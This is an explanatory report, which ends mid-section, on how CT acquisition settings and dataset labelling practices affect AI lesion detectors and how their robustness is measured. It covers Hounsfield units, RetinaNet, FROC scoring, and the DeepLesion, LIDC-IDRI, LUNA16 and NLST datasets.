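# How changes in scanning conditions affect AI detection of lesions in CT images

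## How a CT image is made and how a detector finds lesions in it

Computed tomography (CT) is an X-ray technique that produces cross-sectional images of the body. Radiologists search these images for lesions, which are abnormal spots of tissue. A detector is a machine learning model that can help them by drawing boxes around suspected lesions and giving each box a confidence score. Much of the research concerns lung nodules, small roundish lesions that are sometimes early cancers, because lung screening programmes produce very many chest scans.

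Developers train a detector on scans from particular machines, made with particular radiation doses, processing settings and slice thicknesses. Hospitals then run it on scans made differently. These differences change the numbers in the image, and so can change the detector's output, even when the patient's anatomy is the same. How much the detector's performance changes depends on the physics of the scan and, less obviously, on the measure of performance.

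### From X-ray projections to Hounsfield units

Inside the scanner, an X-ray tube and a curved array of sensors rotate around the patient. At each angle the sensors record how much of the beam has passed through the body. For a single ray, the negative logarithm of the fraction that gets through equals the sum of the attenuation along its path:

$$-\ln\frac{I}{I_0} = \int \mu \, dl$$

Here $I_0$ is the intensity that leaves the tube, $I$ is the intensity that arrives, and $\mu$ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly the tissue at a point absorbs or scatters X-rays. These sums, taken over all angles, form the sinogram. Reconstruction computes the value of $\mu$ at every point from the sinogram.

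For decades the standard method was filtered back projection, which *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) describes step by step. The computer filters each projection, spreads it back across the image grid along the paths that the rays took, and adds up the contributions from all angles. The filter compensates for the blur that the other steps would otherwise produce. The method is fast, but it gives a reading from a few photons the same weight as a reading from millions.

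Iterative reconstruction, which reached the market in 2009 (Willemink and Noël, 2018, *The evolution of image reconstruction for CT*), handles weak readings better. Hybrid versions clean up the raw data, back-project once, and then reduce noise in the image. Model-based versions start from a trial image, compute the projections it would have produced, compare them with the measured ones, correct the image, and repeat. Newer scanners also offer deep learning reconstruction, in which a neural network maps noisy data to a cleaner image. Qurashi warns that at very low doses or strong settings these networks may suppress subtle findings or generate structures that do not exist, and that they can alter the performance of AI software that later processes the images.

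The last step puts the result on a common scale. The European nuclear medicine guideline *FDG PET/CT* gives the formula for the Hounsfield unit (HU):

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}}$$

Water is therefore 0 HU and air is close to −1000 HU. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.18 per centimetre as the attenuation of water at a tube voltage of 120 kilovolts, so a point with half that attenuation is −500 HU. This is a realistic value for a lesion, since subsolid nodules, which look hazy, commonly lie between −750 and −300 HU. The finished scan is a stack of slices called a volume. In most clinical work, each slice has 512 × 512 pixels. A voxel is one pixel with its slice depth, and each voxel has one HU value.

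### The settings that can change

Willemink and Noël list tube current, tube voltage, pitch (how fast the table moves relative to the rotation), voxel size, slice thickness and reconstruction filter among the essential parameters of a CT protocol. They add that different combinations of these settings can give very different image quality at the same radiation dose.

Tube current sets the number of X-ray photons and is usually used to control dose. A lower dose gives a noisier image. Tube voltage sets the energy of the photons, which affects both the dose and the contrast between materials. The reconstruction kernel is a filter that sets the sharpness of the image within each slice and also changes the texture of the noise. Slice thickness is the depth of tissue averaged into one image. A thick slice can reduce the contrast of a small nodule by averaging it with the lung around it. The field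 of view is the width of the reconstructed image. If the image is 512 pixels wide, a 360 mm field gives 0.70 mm pixels and a 250 mm field gives 0.49 mm pixels.

The dose is fixed once the scan is over, but a technician who still has the raw data can recompute the image with another algorithm, kernel or field of view, or with thicker slices. Researchers use this to make paired reconstructions, which are two images from the same raw scan that differ only in these settings.

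Guidelines narrow the range of scan settings but still leave some choice. For lung screening, the European Society of Thoracic Imaging recommends, in *ESR Essentials*, slices of 1.0 mm or thinner, a field of view that covers the lungs but not the whole chest wall, and iterative or deep learning reconstruction instead of filtered back projection. Its recommended dose index rises with body weight, from 0.4 milligray below 50 kg to 1.6 milligray above 80 kg. The society also recommends keeping the settings constant when a radiologist measures a nodule's growth between scans, which implies that the settings affect the measurement.

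Scan settings vary between scanners even in a programme that tries to make their images consistent. *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening* lists recommended protocols for six scanner models at US Veterans Affairs hospitals. The dose index ranges from 0.6 to 2.3 milligray, and one scanner uses a filtered 100-kilovolt beam while the others use 120 kilovolts. The reconstruction kernels are CHEST, Br36f, Br41f and C. Each manufacturer has its own kernels, so a hospital cannot simply copy the kernel setting used for a detector's training images.

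### From a volume to scored boxes

Before a detector processes a scan, software usually resamples it to a fixed voxel size and clips the HU values to a fixed range. Highton and colleagues resampled chest scans to voxels of 0.703 × 0.703 × 1.25 mm and clipped the values to between −1024 and 300 HU. *MS‐Net*, a model that rates the malignancy of nodules, uses a slice spacing of 1.75 mm because that was the median in its data, where slice thickness ranged from 0.6 to 5 mm. Resampling gives every scan the same voxel size but cannot restore detail that a thick slice has averaged away, so a resampled 5 mm scan still looks different from a resampled 1 mm scan.

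RetinaNet is a good example of what comes next. Facebook researchers designed it for ordinary photographs (Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*), and several medical detectors descend from it. It works in this order:

1. A backbone, a convolutional neural network, converts the image into maps of features such as edges, textures and shapes. A feature pyramid arranges these maps at several resolutions, so that fine maps serve small objects and coarse maps serve large ones.
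2. At every position on every map the detector places a set of template boxes, or anchors. The original has nine per position, in three sizes and three proportions, which comes to about 100,000 for one image.
3. One small network gives each anchor a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an object. Another estimates how to shift and stretch the anchor so that it fits.
4. The detector drops boxes that score below 0.05. Where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others (non-maximum suppression).

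Nearly all of the 100,000 anchors contain only background. In training, the small errors on all these easy cases would add up and swamp the errors on the few anchors that matter. Lin and colleagues therefore changed the training penalty from $-\log p_t$ to

$$FL = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With $\gamma = 2$, an anchor that the network already classifies correctly with probability 0.9 incurs a penalty 100 times smaller than before. Training then concentrates on difficult cases, such as (in a chest scan) a vessel in cross-section that resembles a nodule.

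A CT scan is three-dimensional, so developers have to decide how much of the third dimension a detector uses. A 2D detector processes one slice at a time. In a single slice, a nodule and a vessel running through the slice can both appear as a bright disc, and distinguishing them requires the neighbouring slices. A 2.5D detector is a 2D network whose input includes neighbouring slices, in the simplest case stacked like the colour channels of a photograph. A 3D detector processes a block of voxels and outputs 3D boxes.

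*3D Context Enhanced Region-based Convolutional Neural Network for End-to-End Lesion Detection* (Yan, Bagheri and Summers, 2018) measured how much the extra slices help on DeepLesion, a public collection of more than 32,000 lesions of many types. At four false positives per image, a detector given one slice found 79.2% of lesions. Stacking eleven slices as channels raised this to 83.0%. The researchers' design, which extracts features from 27 slices in groups of three and merges them later, reached 85.7%. At half a false positive per image, the gap was much wider, 48.6% against 62.5%. On an earlier split of the data, a fully 3D network given the same 27 slices found fewer lesions than their design (79.7% against 84.4%). The researchers attributed this partly to the 3D network having to be trained from scratch, whereas 2D networks can start from weights learned on millions of photographs.

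That result is from 2018 and may not hold for thin slices. Baumgartner, Jäger and colleagues (2021) built *nnDetection*, a self-configuring 3D detector based on RetinaNet. A whole chest scan does not fit into a graphics processor's memory, so nnDetection processes overlapping blocks and merges the duplicate boxes, giving more weight to boxes near the centre of a block. On LUNA16, a public benchmark of 888 chest scans with fairly thin slices, it outperformed all previous methods that did not add a separate stage for removing false positives.

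With thick slices, 2.5D detectors tend to do better than 3D ones. *From Slices to Sequences* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied lymph nodes in scans with 4 to 5 mm between slices, six to ten times the pixel spacing within a slice. Many nodes appear in only two or three slices, which gives a 3D network little depth information. A 2.5D detector produces flat boxes that hand-tuned rules must join into 3D objects, and these rules sometimes split one node in two or fuse neighbouring nodes. The paper replaced the rules with a transformer network that follows each node from slice to slice. This raised average sensitivity by at least 2.7% over the best 2.5D and 3D methods.

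All these designs rely on consistent slice spacing. Nine neighbouring slices span about 9 mm in a scan with 1 mm spacing, and 45 mm in a scan with 5 mm spacing. Yan and colleagues therefore interpolated every scan to 2 mm spacing.

### Scoring a detector

To score a detector one must first decide when a box counts as having found a lesion. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted box A and the true box B share, divided by the volume that they cover together:

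$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an 8 mm nodule has a true box of 8 × 8 × 8 mm, and the predicted box is the same size but lies 2 mm off along each axis. The boxes share 216 mm³ and together cover 808 mm³, so the IoU is 0.27. Under the threshold of 0.5 that Yan and colleagues used for two-dimensional boxes, the nodule counts as missed and the prediction as a false positive. Under the threshold of 0.1 that Baumgartner and colleagues used, the prediction is a hit. For a 24 mm lesion, the same 2 mm error gives an IoU of 0.63, which passes both thresholds. Strict overlap rules thus penalise detections of small lesions for errors that would not matter to a radiologist.

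LUNA16 counts a mark as a hit if it lies within one nodule radius of the nodule's centre, rather than comparing boxes (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016, *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*). The box above is 3.5 mm off centre and the nodule's radius is 4 mm, so it is a hit. If several marks hit the same nodule, only the highest-scoring one counts. LUNA16 ignores marks on findings that fewer than three of the four radiologists called a nodule of at least 3 mm.

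Once a matching rule is set, a detector can be scored by counting. Suppose two scans contain four nodules, A to D, and a detector outputs seven marks. The table ranks the marks by score, and each row gives the totals from accepting that mark and all those above it. Precision is the share of accepted marks that are real lesions.

| Score | Mark falls on | Sensitivity | False positives per scan | Precision | Score after a one-fifth fall |
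|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | nodule A | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | nodule B | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | vessel | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | nodule C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 0.40 | scar | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | vessel | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | nodule D | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Sensitivity is the share of true lesions that the detector finds. The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots sensitivity against the number of false positives per scan. The LUNA16 benchmark score is the average of the sensitivities at 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false positives per scan. Read as a step function, the curve here gives sensitivities of 0.50, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.79. nnDetection scored 0.930 on LUNA16 itself.

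Average precision, the usual measure in general computer vision, is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity after smoothing out the zigzags. Each nodule contributes a quarter of the width, so the area is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over lesion classes, and often over several IoU thresholds too.

A detector's sensitivity means little without its false-positive rate. *DBT-DINO* (2025) studied lesion detection in breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Its detector, built on the general image model DINOv2, found 52% of lesions at one false positive per volume and 75% at four.

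A hospital uses only one point on the curve. It runs a detection product, which is a commercial, regulator-cleared system built around a detector. The product shows the radiologist only the marks above a confidence threshold, called the operating point. At a threshold of 0.5 in the example, the product finds nodules A, B and C and makes one false mark across the two scans.

Now suppose the hospital lowers the dose and every score falls by a fifth, as in the last column. Nodule A drops from 0.95 to 0.76 and stays above the threshold. Nodule C drops from 0.60 to 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the radiologist no longer sees it marked. Sensitivity falls from 0.75 to 0.50. But the order of the marks stays the same, so the FROC curve, its average and the average precision do not change. Highton and colleagues note that for a product with a fixed threshold built in, average precision reduces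 to precision times sensitivity. In this example, that measure falls from 0.56 to 0.33.

So a change in scanning conditions can make detection worse in two ways. It can lower the scores together, which can be corrected with a new threshold (0.4 in this case), or it can reorder them so that vessels score higher than nodules, which no threshold can correct. Benchmarks that sweep over all thresholds measure only the effect of reordering, but both problems affect a hospital that uses a fixed threshold.

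### Distribution shift and its kinds

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, write it as

$$P_{\text{tr}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{te}}(X,Y)$$

where X is the image, Y is the label (here, the boxes around true lesions), and the subscripts stand for training and for testing or deployment. They then add a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of Z. If radiologists draw the boxes by looking at the image, as they did for LUNA16, the chain runs from anatomy to image to label, and the joint probability splits into three factors:

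$$P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

Each factor can change on its own. A change in $P(X \mid Z)$ is acquisition shift, where a different scanner or protocol produces a different image of the same anatomy. A change in $P(Z)$ is population shift, as when patients are older or smoke more. A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is annotation shift, where different readers would label the same image differently.

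If the label comes from a biopsy instead, the disease causes the anatomy and the anatomy causes the image, so the joint distribution factors as $P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Z)$. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, $P(Y)$. Manifestation shift is a change in the physical form the disease takes, $P(Z \mid Y)$. Acquisition shift is a change in $P(X \mid Z)$ in both cases.

Prevalence can change a detector's evaluation scores even when the detector handles each image the same way. Adding two healthy scans to the worked example, with the usual average of 1.5 false positives per scan, leaves sensitivity and false positives per scan unchanged. But precision at the lowest threshold drops from 0.57 to 0.40, and average precision also drops. This is one reason to prefer the FROC curve when comparing hospitals with different patients.

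The way scans are annotated affects how many lesions are counted and how well a detector scores. Four radiologists read the LUNA16 scans, and 2,290 nodules of at least 3 mm were marked by at least one of them, 1,186 by at least three, and 777 by all four. In the DeepLesion test set, the original labels covered only the lesions that someone had bookmarked in daily work. When Yan and colleagues had two radiologists relabel 300 random slices from it, the number of labelled lesions rose from 305 to 768. Their 27-slice detector had found 84.4% of lesions on the full test set with the old labels, but it found 75.1% on the relabelled slices, with no change in scanner settings.

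Authors use the term covariate shift differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) includes differences in scanners, protocols and patients in covariate shift, which it defines as a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography* (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) uses the term only for differences in the breasts and the masses, and treats acquisition shift separately.

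The assumption that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same may not hold when the scanner changes. It holds if radiologists label each image from what is visible in that image, but then a nodule hidden by noise goes unlabeled, and the detector is not penalized for missing it. The assumption fails if the labels come from a better scan of the same patient or from a biopsy, because a faint patch in a noisy image is less likely to be a real lesion than the same patch in a clean one. Labels of this second kind are needed to measure how much a worse image harms detection.

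In practice, the kinds of shift occur together. Garrucho and colleagues compared six mammography domains, and the two from separate Portuguese collections had different equipment and far more benign masses than the four British ones. It is also hard to identify the cause from the detector's behaviour. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics may alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency. If a nodule detector marks fewer lesions this month, the cause may be the new kernel or healthier patients. Paired reconstructions remove the ambiguity because the patient, the disease and the reference labels are identical in both images.

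A new setting is a shift only if the training data don't already cover it. The database LUNA16 draws on includes scans made at tube currents from 40 to 627 milliamperes, according to *LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction*. But for LUNA16, Setio and colleagues discarded all scans with slices thicker than 3 mm. Training on LUNA16 alone therefore exposes a detector to a wide range of doses but to no 5 mm slices. Castro and colleagues stress that a model's performance is not guaranteed for kinds of variation missing from its training data.

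### Environmental robustness

Highton and colleagues describe robustness as a model's ability to maintain performance on data that differ from its training data in patients, protocol or image artefacts. Environmental robustness is the narrower ability to maintain performance when scanning conditions change. One can express it as the difference $M(c_0) - M(c)$, where $M$ is a performance measure, $c_0$ the familiar conditions and $c$ the new ones, with patients and labels held fixed.

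How robust a detector appears depends on the choice of $M$. In the worked example, the detector is perfectly robust if $M$ is average precision, but $M$ falls by a third if it is sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5. A detector can also be very robust without being very useful, for example if it finds half of all nodules at every dose.

In machine learning, "robustness" often means resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a particular model fail. Highton and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely in medical imaging and are mainly concerned with degradation from the acquisition process. An attacker searches for the most harmful change within a small limit on its size, so adversarial robustness is measured by the worst case. Noise from a lower dose is not designed to make a model fail, and what matters to a hospital is performance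 over the conditions that its scanners actually produce. A detector might therefore fail under attack and still work well at a lower dose. A defence against imperceptible changes also gives little assurance about a switch from 1 mm to 5 mm slices, which alters the image far more than the attacker's limit would permit.

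## Public lesion datasets and what they can test

To measure how scanning conditions affect lesion detection, researchers need scans with marked lesions and recorded scanner settings, ideally with each patient imaged under two settings. Each of the main public CT datasets lacks at least one of these. Most tests therefore rely on whatever variation a dataset contains, and the patients often differ along with the settings.

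| Dataset | Contents | Acquisition shift it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLesion | 32,735 lesions of many types in 32,120 slices from 4,427 patients | 1 mm to 5 mm slices | No record of dose, kernel or scanner |
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 chest scans, each read by four radiologists | Standard to low dose; one manufacturer's kernels to another's | Settings vary together with hospitals and patients |
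| LUNA16 | 888 of the LIDC-IDRI scans, with 1,186 nodules | As for LIDC-IDRI, and 1.25 mm to 2.5 mm slices | No thick slices |
| NLST | Low-dose chest scans from a screening trial | Smooth to sharp kernel on the same raw scan | No ready-made boxes |

### DeepLesion

DeepLesion was built from measurements that radiologists made during patient care at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). To follow a tumour during treatment, they draw two lines across it on screen, one along its longest diameter and one at right angles. The hospital's image archive stored these measurements, and NIH researchers converted them into bounding boxes. About a quarter of the lesions are in the lungs, and the rest are in the liver, lymph nodes, kidneys, bones and elsewhere. The dataset is still in use. *MedRoute* (2026), a system that directs medical cases to specialist AI agents, was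 tested partly on 4,831 DeepLesion slices.

DeepLesion is useful for robustness testing mainly because it mixes slice thicknesses. Yang, He and colleagues (2020) report in *AlignShift* that 48.66% of its slices are 1 mm thick and 50.26% are 5 mm thick. A researcher can train on one group and test on the other, or score them separately, as Yang and colleagues did. Average sensitivity was 0.8 to 4.1 points lower on the thick slices, depending on the detector. But the two groups contain different lesions, and a hospital may choose 5 mm slices for different kinds of examination, so part of that gap may not be due to thickness.

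DeepLesion is of little use for testing the effects of dose or reconstruction kernel, because its files list pixel size, slice spacing, display window and the patient's age and sex, but not tube current, kernel or scanner model. It probably contains some paired reconstructions of the same scan. Ma, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative analysis of the improvement provided by comprehensive annotation on CT*, count 14,601 image series from 10,594 examinations. Series from one examination can differ in kernel, but they can also differ in the timing of the contrast agent, which means a separate exposure. Without a record of the kernel, researchers cannot reliably identify the true pairs.

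Pixel size varies from 0.175 to 0.977 mm, with a mean of 0.802 mm, according to *Improving RetinaNet for CT Lesion Detection with Dense Masks from Weak RECIST* (2019). This variation makes the labels inconsistent, because the NIH researchers drew each box around the two measurement lines and then added 5 pixels on every side. Five pixels are 0.9 mm in the finest images and 4.9 mm in the coarsest, so the reference box of a 10 mm lesion can be anywhere from 12 to 20 mm wide. A 12 mm square inside a 20 mm square has an IoU of 0.36, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. Many detectors resample every slice to a common pixel size, which removes the information needed to predict the padding.

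### LIDC-IDRI and LUNA16

Seven academic centres and eight medical imaging companies built LIDC-IDRI (Lung Image Database Consortium and Image Database Resource Initiative). Its scans have tube voltages of 120 to 140 kilovolts and a mean tube current of 222 milliamperes, according to *LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction*.

Because each manufacturer has its own kernels, the effect of the kernel is hard to isolate. If a detector does worse on scans with one manufacturer's sharp kernel, the cause may be the kernel, the scanner, or the patients at the hospitals that own it. The effect of dose is also hard to isolate, since low-dose scans are typical of screening, where most people are healthy. Comparing results across such scans can therefore suggest a problem but cannot establish its cause. Jacobs, van Rikxoort and colleagues made this kind of comparison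 in *Computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016), running two commercial systems and one academic system on 888 LIDC-IDRI scans to assess the influence of contrast agent, slice thickness and kernel.

Besides scans with thick slices, the organisers of the LUNA16 challenge removed those with missing slices or uneven spacing. LUNA16's *Data* page gives the thickness limit as 2.5 mm rather than 3 mm. *Performance analysis of a computer-aided detection system for lung nodules in CT* (Narayanan, Hardie and Kebede, 2018) compared 192 LUNA16 scans with 1.25 mm slices to 283 with 2.5 mm slices. LUNA16 averages 1.34 nodules per scan, so these groups would contain about 256 and 378 nodules. If the true sensitivity is 85% in both, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 6 points between them, so the comparison could not distinguish a smaller effect of thickness from chance. To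 test 5 mm slices on LUNA16, a researcher has to compute them from thinner ones.

LUNA16 also has few non-solid nodules, which are hazy throughout and are the most interesting type at low dose. Of its 1,186 nodules, 64 are non-solid, 189 are part-solid and 933 are solid. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 64 nodules would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

### NLST and better-documented collections

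The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) compared low-dose CT with chest radiographs in people at high risk of lung cancer. Because all its CT scans are low-dose, they are of little use for testing the effect of a change from standard to low dose. But many were reconstructed with both a smooth and a sharp kernel, so they can be used to test the effect of changing the kernel.

Scoring such a test still requires someone to annotate the nodules. Aidence, a company that entered the LUNA16 challenge, had its own radiologists annotate NLST scans before training its detector on them. Without annotations, a researcher can compare the detector's marks on the two versions of a scan. A mark that appears with only one kernel is evidence that the detector is sensitive to the kernel, but it does not show which result is correct.

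*INSPECT* (2023), a Stanford collection of chest scans for research on blood clots in the lungs, is well documented. Its tables count the scans by manufacturer and by slice thickness, with 16,911 at 1 mm, 8,600 at 3 mm and only eight at 2 mm, so researchers can see which comparisons are feasible. The collection is not designed for lesion detection, but a detection dataset with similar tables, including counts by dose and kernel, would be very useful.

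### Lesions that nobody marked

Summers (2017) already noted in *DeepLesion* that radiologists normally annotate only one lesion even when several are present. The relabelling of 300 slices described above suggested that many lesions in DeepLesion are unlabelled, and Ma and colleagues then used most of the dataset to measure how many labels are missing.

Three radiologists marked every solid lesion from the top of the lungs to the bottom of the pelvis in 4,145 patients, usually in one examination per patient. They counted lymph nodes only if the short axis was at least 10 mm, and skipped patients with more than 30 lesions. They added 21,775 lesions to the 12,542 already marked, so the original labels had covered only 37% of the lesions in these examinations.

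Ma and colleagues trained the same detector, MVP-Net, on the original and the fuller labels:

| Training labels | Test labels | Mean sensitivity | At 0.5 false positives per image | At 4 false positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 84.3% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Original | Full | 56.1% | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Full | Full | 66.0% | 45.6% | 78.5% |
| Original and full combined | Full | 67.8% | 47.9% | 80.7% |

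Finding an unmarked lesion counts as a false positive, which makes a detector look worse than it is, but missing one doesn't count as an error, which makes the detector look better. The second effect was clearly larger in this experiment, probably because radiologists tend to measure conspicuous lesions that a detector also finds easily. Training on full labels, with a similar number of lesions, recovered about 10 of the 28 lost points. The new test set may also be harder than routine scans, because the researchers chose each patient's examination with the most lesions.

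High scores on the official test set should therefore be interpreted with some caution. In *Universal Lesion Detection in CT Scans using Neural Network Ensembles*, Mattikalli, Mathai and Summers (2021) reached 91.7% sensitivity at four false positives per image, close to MVP-Net's score before the relabelling.

Incomplete labels can also hide differences between detectors. In *Universal Lesion Detection by Learning from Multiple Heterogeneously Labeled Datasets* (Yan, Cai and colleagues, 2020), a radiologist fully marked 1,071 blocks of slices from the DeepLesion test set, adding 2,023 lesions to the existing 1,642. The paper's new detector beat the previous best by 1.4 to 2.3 points on the official test set, but by 9.4 points (41.8% against 32.4%) on the fully marked blocks. One test counts false positives per slice and the other per block, so the labels may not fully explain the larger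 gap.

For robustness, the danger is that missing labels hide a loss. Suppose that 100 slices contain 100 marked and 100 unmarked lesions, and that noise mainly affects the fainter, unmarked ones:

| | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Marked lesions found | 90 | 86 |
| Unmarked lesions found | 60 | 36 |
| Marks on normal tissue | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity, as scored | 90% | 86% |
| False positives per slice, as scored | 1.00 | 0.76 |
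| True sensitivity | 75% | 61% |
| True false positives per slice | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The detector has lost 14 points of sensitivity with no improvement to offset the loss, but the test shows a loss of only 4 points and a quarter fewer false positives. That looks like a harmless change of operating point. Paired reconstructions do not solve this problem, because the same labels are missing from both versions of the image.

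DeepLesion also has boxes only on key slices, the ones on which a radiologist made a measurement. The neighbouring slices, usually 30 mm above and below, are unlabelled, and the rest of the scan is not in the release. Every slice in the official test set therefore contains a lesion, so a false-positive rate from these slices gives little idea of how many false marks a radiologist would see on a whole scan, most of which is normal tissue. If a new kernel made a detector mark healthy vessels in other parts of the body, this test could miss it.

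### Training with missing labels

Missing labels harm training because the usual loss treats every region without a box as normal tissue, so it penalises the detector for recognising unmarked lesions. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, instead treat a box as good evidence of an object and draw no conclusion where there is no box.

Let $\pi$ be the share of candidate regions that really contain a lesion. Let $R_u^-$ be the average penalty from treating all unlabelled regions as background, and $R_p^-$ the average penalty from treating the marked lesions as background. The unlabelled regions are a mixture of lesions and normal tissue, so the part of the penalty that comes from normal tissue can be found by subtraction, as $R_u^- - \pi R_p^-$. The training loss becomes

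$$L = \pi R_p^+ + \max\left(0,\; R_u^- - \pi R_p^-\right)$$

where $R_p^+$ is the average penalty for failing to recognise marked lesions. The maximum stops a flexible network from pushing the second term below zero by memorising its training data. Since $\pi$ is unknown and rises as the network learns to propose better regions, the method estimates it from the share of proposed regions that score at least 0.5, smoothed over time.

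This loss gave better results than the standard one on DeepLesion. It also helped on everyday photographs from which the researchers had randomly deleted labels, but a smaller set of completely labelled images with the same number of labels was still better. That agrees with the result from MVP-Net. Another problem with DeepLesion is that the subtraction uses marked lesions as stand-ins for unmarked ones. Radiologists do not choose at random what to measure, so the marked lesions are probably too conspicuous to represent the rest.

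Yan and colleagues instead searched for the missing lesions. Their 2020 method compares a detector's proposals with the marked lesions in the same patient's other images, and added 27,000 lesions to the training data. Of the 100 added lesions they checked, 90 were real. Both approaches improve the detector, but neither corrects the test set, which a radiologist still needs to review.

### Disagreement between readers

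LIDC-IDRI has much more complete labels because its radiologists were looking for nodules rather than following known tumours. Four of them first read each scan independently and sorted their findings into nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules, and other abnormalities. Each then reviewed the scan again with the other three readers' marks visible. They did not have to agree, and 688 of the 2,290 nodules in the LUNA16 scans still had the support of only one reader.

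LUNA16's three-of-four rule keeps these disputed findings out of the score. It excludes 1,104 nodules, along with 11,509 marks on smaller nodules and 19,004 on other abnormalities. This is a sensible way to compare detectors because it doesn't penalize them over findings that experts disagree about.

LUNA16 is less useful for testing robustness because its score leaves out nodules that too few readers accepted. These nodules are likely to be small, faint or oddly shaped, so noise or thicker slices would probably hide them first. If a detector stops finding them at a lower dose, its LUNA16 score stays the same. A researcher can check for this by also scoring the 416 nodules that exactly two readers accepted, and reporting the change in sensitivity for each level of agreement.

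Annotations by four readers can still miss nodules. Setio and colleagues started with about 222 false positives from a combination of the best systems, an average of 0.25 per scan. After removing obvious errors and marks near known lesions, they gave the remaining 127 to four expert readers. At least three of the four accepted 69 as nodules of 3 mm or more. Nearly a third of the 222 marks would therefore have counted as true nodules under LUNA16's own rule. The problem is worst at the strict end of the FROC curve, where systems are allowed an average of only 1/8 or 1/4 of a false positive per scan.

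Pathology would settle some of these disputes but is often unavailable. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, which tested a detector on 1 mm and 2 mm reconstructions, had no pathological diagnoses and used the consensus of two radiologists instead.

### Overlap between training and test data

An external test uses scans from a source that played no part in developing the detector. Every LUNA16 scan comes from LIDC-IDRI, so training on one dataset and testing on the other is not an external test. Both datasets are licensed for commercial use, and some detection products were trained on LUNA16. Such a product may score well on either dataset partly because it memorised scans during training.

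The challenge allowed entrants to train on the test data through cross-validation. The organisers split the 888 scans into ten subsets, keeping each patient's scans together. An entrant trained on nine subsets, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every subset had served as the test. Keeping patients together matters because, as *CNN models discriminating between pulmonary micro-nodules and non-nodules from CT images* points out, eight people in LIDC-IDRI have duplicate scans. But with a random split, the same hospitals, scanners and readers supply both the training and the test scans, so a cross-validated LUNA16 score contains almost no information about acquisition shift. To measure the effect of that shift, a researcher has to split the scans by scanning conditions, for example by training on one manufacturer's scans and testing on another's.

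The entrants' descriptions in Setio and colleagues show how hard it is to trace overlap between development and test scans. Of the seven complete detection systems, four were developed with LIDC-IDRI or LUNA16 scans. Aidence used NLST, and a Chinese company used its own scans. The maker of the seventh, a commercial product, gave no details, citing confidentiality. In a separate track for removing false positives, one entrant compared three network designs on LUNA16 and submitted the best. Its cross-validation kept the training and test patients apart, but the entrant had already used the test scans to choose the design.

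Training and test data can also overlap when a detector is combined with other software. LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark for reconstructing low-dose scans, consists of simulated measurements based on LIDC-IDRI images. If a noise-reduction network trained on LoDoPaB-CT processes images for a detector, and the combination is tested on LUNA16, the network may have been trained on some of the test patients even if the detector was not. The benefit of noise reduction would then look larger than it is. Detectors trained on several datasets raise the same issue. The 2020 detector by Yan and colleagues was trained on DeepLesion and 80% of LUNA16, so only the remaining 20% could be used to test it on lung nodules.

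A robustness test compares a detector with itself, but it needs patients who were not in the detector's training data just as much as an ordinary accuracy test does. If the detector has memorised the original scans, its baseline is too high, and degrading the images may remove that advantage along with some real ability, making the detector look less robust than it is. The detector might also recognise the same anatomy through the added noise and look more robust than it is. The size and direction of the error are hard to predict.

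## Noise and radiation dose

Noise in a CT image is the variation in HU values between voxels of the same tissue. It increases as the radiation dose falls, by an amount that is quite predictable from physics. The effect on an AI detector is harder to predict because reconstruction software removes some of the noise and changes the texture of the rest.

### From photon counts to image noise

If an average of $N$ photons reach a sensor along a ray, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 photons, the typical error is 100, or 1%. With a quarter as many (2,500), it is 50, or 2%.

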